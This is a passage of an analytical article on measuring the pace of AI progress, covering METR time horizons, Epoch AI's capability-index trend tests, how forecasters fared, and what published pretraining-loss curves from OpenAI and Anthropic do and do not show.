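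Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later and used up most of the added room. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 therefore depends largely on a handful of tasks, most of which METR had never timed anyone doing. Cotra, who works at METR, regards the 14 solved tasks as strong evidence in themselves but doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

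Small statistical choices also matter more when a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit away from extreme values. When METR corrected it in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. The figures in the table for models up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

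Mythos Preview's interval lies entirely inside Opus 4.6's, so the two figures are poor evidence of how much the frontier moved between the models. Both are clearly far above GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and more if someone fails. Models may also improve before the tasks are ready. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the frontier horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours and doubted that METR could build enough similar tasks to measure it.

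### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published an assessment titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The researchers model a capability index called the MCI alongside the time horizon. They cover public models and focus on skills that could speed up AI research.

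They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others with no single correct answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the March 2025 paper gave seven. Four months is close to the figure for models released since 2023.

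In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This result would mean more if we knew what share of human proposals the same researchers would have accepted. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs, could plausibly explain the gap. A program can check code or a mathematical answer in moments and reward the model, but it can take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work and welcomed METR's attempt to test it.

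Open-ended tasks avoid the old ceiling, but people have to score the answers, which is slow and makes the results depend partly on the scorers' judgment. A task that every model fails is also no better than a saturated one for estimating the pace of progress. To fit a trend for judgment, as it has for coding, METR would need tasks on which models sometimes succeed.

### What the 80% horizon adds

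The 50% horizon is a good indicator of what models can sometimes do. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who can't easily check the work or for whom a failure would have serious consequences. The two horizons grow by the same factor as long as the steepness of the success curve doesn't change, and METR describes their long-run trends as very similar.

The 50% and 80% horizons can still grow at different rates from one model to the next. When GPT-5 came out, its 50% horizon was 49% longer than o3's, but its 80% horizon was only 25% longer. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. The March correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours, which is not enough by itself to bring its ratio down to GPT-5's.

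A wide gap means success falls slowly as tasks get longer. On those first estimates, Opus 4.6 would succeed on half of the tasks that take people nearly two working days, but would fail about a quarter of two-hour tasks. A wide gap also makes the 50% horizon harder to estimate precisely. If the success rate at the old horizon rose from 50% to 55%, GPT-5's horizon would lengthen by about 28%, but Opus 4.6's would lengthen by about 46%.

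The 80% horizon is useful because it falls among shorter tasks, of which METR has plenty. But it is not an independent check, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, and failures on day-long tasks can change that curve's slope. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also fell within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length. Slower growth in the 80% horizon after that point could partly mean that frontier models had reached task lengths where difficulty rises faster.

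The choice of threshold matters for testing forecasts. A commenter on tdo's post argued that GPT-5's 25-minute horizon was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario whose faster-than-exponential curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. Two months after that date, Opus 4.6's first 80% figure was about 1 hour. The gap may be wider in practice, since *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google than extrapolations from METR's data imply.

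### Why growth might become faster than exponential

In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. If a forecast of faster-than-exponential growth misses an early date, that does not refute the reasoning behind it.

If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a horizon of 12 hours would reach about six years of full-time work after ten doublings. This would take 26 months, instead of 40 if every doubling took four months. With the shrinking doubling times, the horizon would be infinite by month 40, which would mean only that a task's length no longer limited the model.

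Cotra gives a reason to think something like this could happen. Several people cannot sensibly share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and organisations almost always split projects that take years into smaller pieces. Many large software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out.

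METR's data have not settled the question. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the best of those models had horizons of around an hour, and Cotra's argument is about tasks that take weeks. There are signs that the argument holds for unusually well-specified software. Agents have produced a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

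The main objection is that splitting up a project well is itself long and difficult. People who work on one piece benefit from understanding the whole, and written plans never capture all of that understanding. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without this understanding might take two months. An agent that can only finish two-week tasks then couldn't produce the plan that the other agents need.

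How much this matters depends on whether planning takes a smaller share of the work as projects grow. If it always takes a third, and agents can't divide the planning among themselves, an agent with a two-month horizon could run a six-month project but not a two-year one. Delegation would triple the length of the projects it could handle, and growth would then continue at the old rate. If the share shrinks towards zero, or agents can divide the planning, the limit could disappear. Agents also have some advantages over human teams, since they are cheap and don't tire, so they can keep far more detailed records.

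Cotra thinks full delegation probably won't work but may go surprisingly far in software. The judgment results in METR's November update support some of that caution. Whoever runs a multi-year project has to choose what is worth doing, often long before anyone can check the choice. A model could finish many two-week coding tasks without any practice in making such choices.

Very long horizons may also stop being a useful measure. METR excludes work that people can easily divide, which would rule out most year-long projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need. A project that a thousand people could finish in a week would then count as a week's work, even if it would take one person many years.

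## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

Scores are noisy, so any series of model releases has stretches where progress looks faster or slower than in the rest. To establish that one of these is a trend break, a researcher must show that a curve with a change in slope predicts new models' scores better than a curve without one.

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran this test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests that includes FrontierMath, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch AI built the mathematics and WeirdML indexes with the same kind of statistical model as the ECI.

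### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *t* is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models |
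| Piecewise linear | a line with at most one bend | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | rises, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^*ct* | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at a fixed date |

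A curve with more constants nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared how well the curves forecast new data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of all later models. Then it added the next model to the fitted data, predicted the rest again, and repeated this until no models were left to predict. Statisticians call this expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cut-off.

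A rough calculation with later ECI data shows how a forecast from a fitted curve can fail. A straight line fitted to the five record scores from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises 2.3 points a year and predicts about 130 for December 2024, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that month.

The reasoning split gave the best forecasts overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI also checked how easily the ranking changed when it left out single releases or short periods. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the split, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence about how fast it is now. The split implies a steady pace from here on, while the hyperbola implies a pace that rises without limit.

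The test has some weaknesses. Epoch AI already knew about reasoning models when it chose its curves, whereas a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had little reason to include a reasoning split. The three measures also overlap, because FrontierMath counts towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures. And "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes made within a few months. Companies let models compute for longer before answering, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. It's impossible to tell from the timing alone which of these mattered.

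WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

Epoch AI itself warns against generalising from the other three measures. They focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and where a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

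### Why the published slopes disagree

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier's ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Its update with September 2026 data gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed 14 points a year in November.

For the first pair, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two lines that met at each date, and kept the best fit. It then compared the bent line with a straight one on two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra constants. The bent line scored better on both, by a ratio of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in about 90% of the samples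 on AIC and 80% on BIC.

This is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are much less certain. The 90% interval for the size is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024.

That doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The method fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. The method would therefore show a jump in September 2024 as a bend several months earlier.

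Errors in release dates can also shift the estimated break. The December 2025 data list Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a May 2024 date. The later data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The first analysis therefore seems to have placed a large jump in the frontier about four months too early, just after the estimated break.

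The slopes before the break differ mainly because the two analyses start at different dates and include different models. The December 2025 scores give the following rates between selected records:

| Stretch of the frontier | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM (December 2021) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 16.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 26.7 | 17 |

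The figure of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a fast climb and a nearly flat year. The year after GPT-4 looks unusual when the comparison starts in 2021, and 2024 looks partly like a return to the earlier pace. But the early scores are very uncertain. The interval for Google's GLaM is 89 to 116, and starting instead from DeepMind's Gopher, released five days earlier, would raise the first rate from 13 to 17 points a year. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

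The figure of 6 points a year is for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Five of the ten models on that line came out after the first reasoning models, when non-reasoning models were no longer at the frontier. The frontier rose only 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. Progress sped up by a factor of a little under two, a little over two or nearly five, depending on the baseline.

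### How long a change takes to show

If scores scatter randomly around a straight trend, the standard error of the measured slope is:

slope error = *σ* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

Here *σ* is the typical distance of a score from the trend, each *t* is a release date, and *t̄* is the average release date. The error shrinks when there are more releases and, above all, when they span a longer time.

Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and slows to 7, and scores scatter around the trend by 2 points. The last column gives the chance that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the slowdown, if the old slope and the scatter are known exactly.

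| Evenly spaced releases | Slope error, points a year | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three in half a year | 5.7 | 24% |
| Six in half a year | 4.8 | 31% |
| Six in a year | 2.4 | 83% |

If the pace of progress halved, the change would usually be detectable after a year but not after six months. Having twice as many releases in those six months would barely help, because they would still cover too little time.

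The 13 record-setting models behind Epoch AI's line for reasoning models scatter around it by about 1.2 points, less than the 2 points assumed earlier. With a scatter of 1.2, three releases in half a year would reveal the slowdown slightly more than half the time if the releases were independent observations, but record-setting models are not independent.

A model joins the list only by beating the previous record, so models with lucky scores are more likely to be on it, and each lucky score makes the next record harder to set. Some entries are also closely related models. For instance, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that use more computing for each answer. If the six releases in the example were three pairs of related models, and both models in each pair had the same error, the slope error over a year would rise from 2.4 to 3.2 points. The true uncertainty is therefore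 larger than an estimate based on the number of points on a chart.

### More releases and new leaders

Companies can make frontier progress appear to speed up by releasing models more often. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average 3 points behind the internal one. If it switches to every two months, the average lag falls to 1 point. The public model gains an extra 2 points during the switch, although research has not sped up.

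More releases also mean more chances of a lucky score. If four equally able models have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will average about 2 points above their true ability. Records became more frequent: there were five in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13 in the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

Epoch AI addressed part of this problem by preparing its data in four ways. One version used only record scores, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line to the next one. With daily values, a month with many releases counts no more than one with few. The main conclusions held in all four versions, so release frequency is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up.

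A change of leader can also change the slope of the frontier, even if no company speeds up. Suppose company A is 8 points ahead and gains 8 points a year, while company B gains 16. B overtakes A after a year, and the slope of the frontier doubles. If every company improves at a constant rate, a change of leader can only make the frontier steeper, because a company has to improve faster than the leader to overtake it.

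OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic set one. The rate of 14 points a year therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's progress. When the lead changes also depends on the test. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding. On the general ECI, however, OpenAI set every record from December 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic took the lead only in June.

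The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speed-up, at different times. If so, a chart that combines the two companies could make the whole industry appear to keep accelerating. The September 2026 scores allow a rough check.

| Company | Stretch | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 16 |
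| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 23 |

OpenAI appears to speed up in September 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, which would fit the argument well. Anthropic's last figure is uncertain, though, because it depends on two scores less than seven months apart. Given their published intervals, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 31 points a year.

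OpenAI's record within the reasoning era makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic really sped up. OpenAI's best score rose at 7 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, and then at 21 points a year up to GPT-5.5 Pro the following April. Either OpenAI sped up a second time, at about the same time as Anthropic, or swings of this size are ordinary noise, in which case Anthropic's speed-up could be noise too. The evidence for OpenAI's jump in September 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for any later change at either company.

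### Three past calls

The ECI record rose from 136.6 in November 2024 to 142.7 in December and 155.1 a year later. Frontier models were therefore still improving in late 2024, when many people wrongly said the frontier had plateaued because pretraining, a model's initial training on large amounts of text, had reached its limits.

There was more support for the narrower claim that models without reasoning were improving more slowly than the frontier. GPT-4.5 was the best non-reasoning model when it came out in February 2025, but it scored 5 points less than o1 had ten weeks earlier. Non-reasoning models were still improving, so "slower" describes their progress better than "plateau".

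The next claim of a slowdown came in August 2025, when many people found GPT-5 disappointing. GPT-5 scored 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line passes through 150.1 on the day of its release. This match is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks, because GPT-5's score is 150 by definition and Epoch AI fitted the line to data that included GPT-5 and later models.

Some data that autumn suggested a slowdown. Between o3 and GPT-5 Pro, the record rose at 7 points a year, half the usual pace, for nearly six months, much like the slowdown in the illustration. Then Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by almost 3 points in November, and GPT-5.2 Pro brought it back to the trend line on December 11.

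In spring 2026, the worry was that progress had sped up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, but on Anthropic's own index it was about six months of progress ahead. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an outside estimate of Mythos Preview's ECI, about 161, was roughly on trend. A commenter pointed out that this estimate was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it was not an independent measurement.

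Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. Todd also considered that models might have learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI might be speeding up AI research. Either would imply lasting acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called the evidence for the second explanation "extremely limited".

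Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's trend line in April, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 points above it in June. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both about 2 points below it. These scores look like scatter around a steady trend.

Todd also checked METR's 80% time horizon, expecting it to be around 6 hours for Mythos Preview. Todd later reported that the frontier reached 3 hours in April, and that in October a forecast of 6 hours by year-end was still only "on track". Progress on this measure was fast, but slower than the supposed acceleration had implied.

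A new candidate appeared in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch AI's September trend line implies about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the score is at the top of the interval. But Epoch AI fitted that line before it switched to the Bayesian method that Barry describes, so the two may not be on the same scale.

### Scoring the forecasters

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would take six months, six to 18 months would have been a good guess.

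| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, by Todd | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, by Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, by most forecasters | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by superforecasters | $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

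The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%.

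Todd explains these errors by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so the forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one was 14, so a forecast of 10 points a year would be 6 points too low after 18 months even if the pace stayed at 14. The missed forecasts are therefore good evidence that the 2024 speed-up lasted, but they don't show that a second one followed.

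Todd also admits to misreading low benchmark scores. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, so a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as large a gain in ability as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another 2 points will badly underestimate the scores of the next few models.

The result also depends on whose forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failed predictions included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. A list of the most prominent predictions will naturally contain more overstatement than a survey that asks everyone the same questions.

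*AI 2027*, the scenario with a faster-than-exponential time horizon, overestimated the pace of progress but underestimated revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so "almost everyone underestimated it" fairly describes forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, but not every forecast about AI.

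### What would count as flattening

The same tests could detect a slowdown, but Epoch AI would need to change its list of curves. Five of the eight can only bend upwards when scores are rising. A fair test would add curves that bend downwards, such as a quadratic with a negative *c* or an S-curve. The test would show a slowdown if one of these, or a line with a shallower second part, predicted the next six months better than the straight trend since September 2024. It would also have to predict better when Epoch AI left out any single release and in all four versions of the data.

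Under the illustrative assumptions, a measured slope below about 9 points a year, over a year with six records, would be significant evidence that the pace had fallen from 14 points a year. A slope of 7 points a year over only six months would not be, as the autumn of 2025 showed.

The scores would all have to come from the same fit. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in Jaeho Lee's analysis and 169 when Mantell and Stewart reported on the index in October. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 over the same period, which suggests that much of the change was in the scale. A shift of 2 or 3 points is as large as two months of progress at the current pace, so it could hide a slowdown or create the appearance of one.

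A slowdown might first appear as a long wait for the next record. A chart that shows only new records would gain no points during that wait, but carrying the last record forward each day makes it visible. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. No model beat it before September, and by the start of that month the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, close to the line again. A gap of three months is therefore within the normal range. A rise of only 0.3 points in nearly a year, as happened after GPT-4, would be a clear case of flattening today.

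The slowdown would also have to appear on more than one measure. The ECI could flatten only because its benchmarks had saturated, and METR's current tasks are too short to measure a slowdown among the best models. Evidence from work that programs can't easily check would be especially useful, because it has no established trend yet. A researcher would also need to know whether companies were still releasing their best models, because withholding them slows the improvement of publicly available models even if research hasn't slowed.

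## What pretraining loss shows about progress

A company can measure a model's pretraining loss before releasing the model, or even before finishing its training. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for most of their past models and a few unreleased ones.

### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average over all positions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

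Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a program these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0.22 |
| Second | 50% | 0.69 |
| Third | 25% | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.77 |

Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is about 2.2 here. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Loss also measures compression, because a model that predicts text better can be used to store it in a smaller file. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. A loss of 0.77 is about 1.1 bits per token.

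### A floor instead of a ceiling

Once a model answers a benchmark question correctly, its score on that question can't rise, but its loss keeps falling as long as it becomes more confident in the right token. If the probability of that token goes from 90% to 99%, its contribution to the total loss drops from 0.105 to 0.010.

Loss does have a floor, though, because nobody could fully predict which name a programmer will pick for a variable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) models this with the formula

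*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began. The prediction was very accurate, which is a large part of why researchers like the measure.

Published loss figures come without a value for the floor, *c*, so it is hard to say how large an improvement is. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes 19% of the loss that a model could still eliminate, compared with half if the floor is 0.70.

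Small falls in loss can matter because most tokens are easy to predict. After an opening bracket and a familiar function name, the next few tokens of a program are often obvious, and every recent model gets them right. Suppose one token in 100 is a real decision, and a new model raises the probability of the right choice there from 1% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.04, but the model now makes the right choice there half the time instead of almost never.

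*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on many tasks, as long as they shared training text and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. The paper tested models straight out of pretraining, whereas the frontier models people use get a great deal of further training after that stage.

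### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on November 22 to support a proposal that AI developers set limits on development based partly on loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked loss privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it measured loss on a fixed sample of its internal code that it kept out of training.

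GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99. By the time loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models had begun to resolve open mathematical problems. At that level, a model needs 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to store the same code. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only make use of it. On this view, loss is the natural quantity to track. It covers many abilities in one number, and a company can measure it before RL begins. Pachocki also hopes loss could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.

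Pretraining loss would give only a vague warning of new capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Someone who knew in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 could have inferred that models would be better, but not that they would be solving research problems in mathematics.

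Loss also fell very unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to the data and puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, which is right about 2026. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss.

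Over those three years, loss barely moved, while OpenAI's models gained 27 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Loss then began to fall several times faster, but the ECI did not rise several times faster. The relationship between loss and the ECI has not been stable enough to convert one into the other.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for RL. Kaplan illustrates the problem by pairing OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The table adds Epoch AI's public scores.

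| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is ahead by about a year of progress at the ECI's recent pace. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in ability. The AECI depends on benchmarks that outsiders can't inspect, but the public ECI puts the models in the same order with similar gaps. The later GPT-5.5 has roughly the same loss as GPT-4.5, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, but its ECI is 21 points higher.

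The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Anthropic's more recent models follow loss much better:

| Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
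|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Apart from the August model, every fall in loss comes with a rise in ability. This doesn't show that better pretraining produced the gains, because Anthropic was presumably improving its RL during the same months, and two things that both improve over time will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The gains also weren't proportional to the falls in loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 AECI points higher than Fable 5 with a loss 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored only 2 points higher than Opus 5.5, though the fall in loss was three times as large.

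### Why the two companies' levels are not comparable

Pretraining losses don't show which of two models is better when companies measure them differently. No one believes that Claude 1, released in March 2023, is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, although Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, meaning the dates at which they bend and the factor by which they steepen. The levels aren't comparable because each company tests on its own code, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. The units may also differ. If OpenAI's tokens averaged three characters each, a loss of 0.9 per token would be the same as 0.3 per character. Slopes in loss per year have the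 same problem, since making tokens half as long would roughly halve both the level and the slope.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 0.04 a year from there to the November model. Its pace roughly doubled, whereas OpenAI's rose sevenfold. Even the doubling may be an overestimate, because Anthropic had not yet released the November model. OpenAI's sudden speedup therefore looks more like a change at OpenAI than a change across the field.

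Token length can also distort a single company's curve. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. Longer tokens divide the same total loss among fewer predictions, which raises the average loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old tokens, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be an artefact of the switch. The 2024 switch could not explain a bend in the curve in 2026, though.

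### How much open-weight models improve at the same loss

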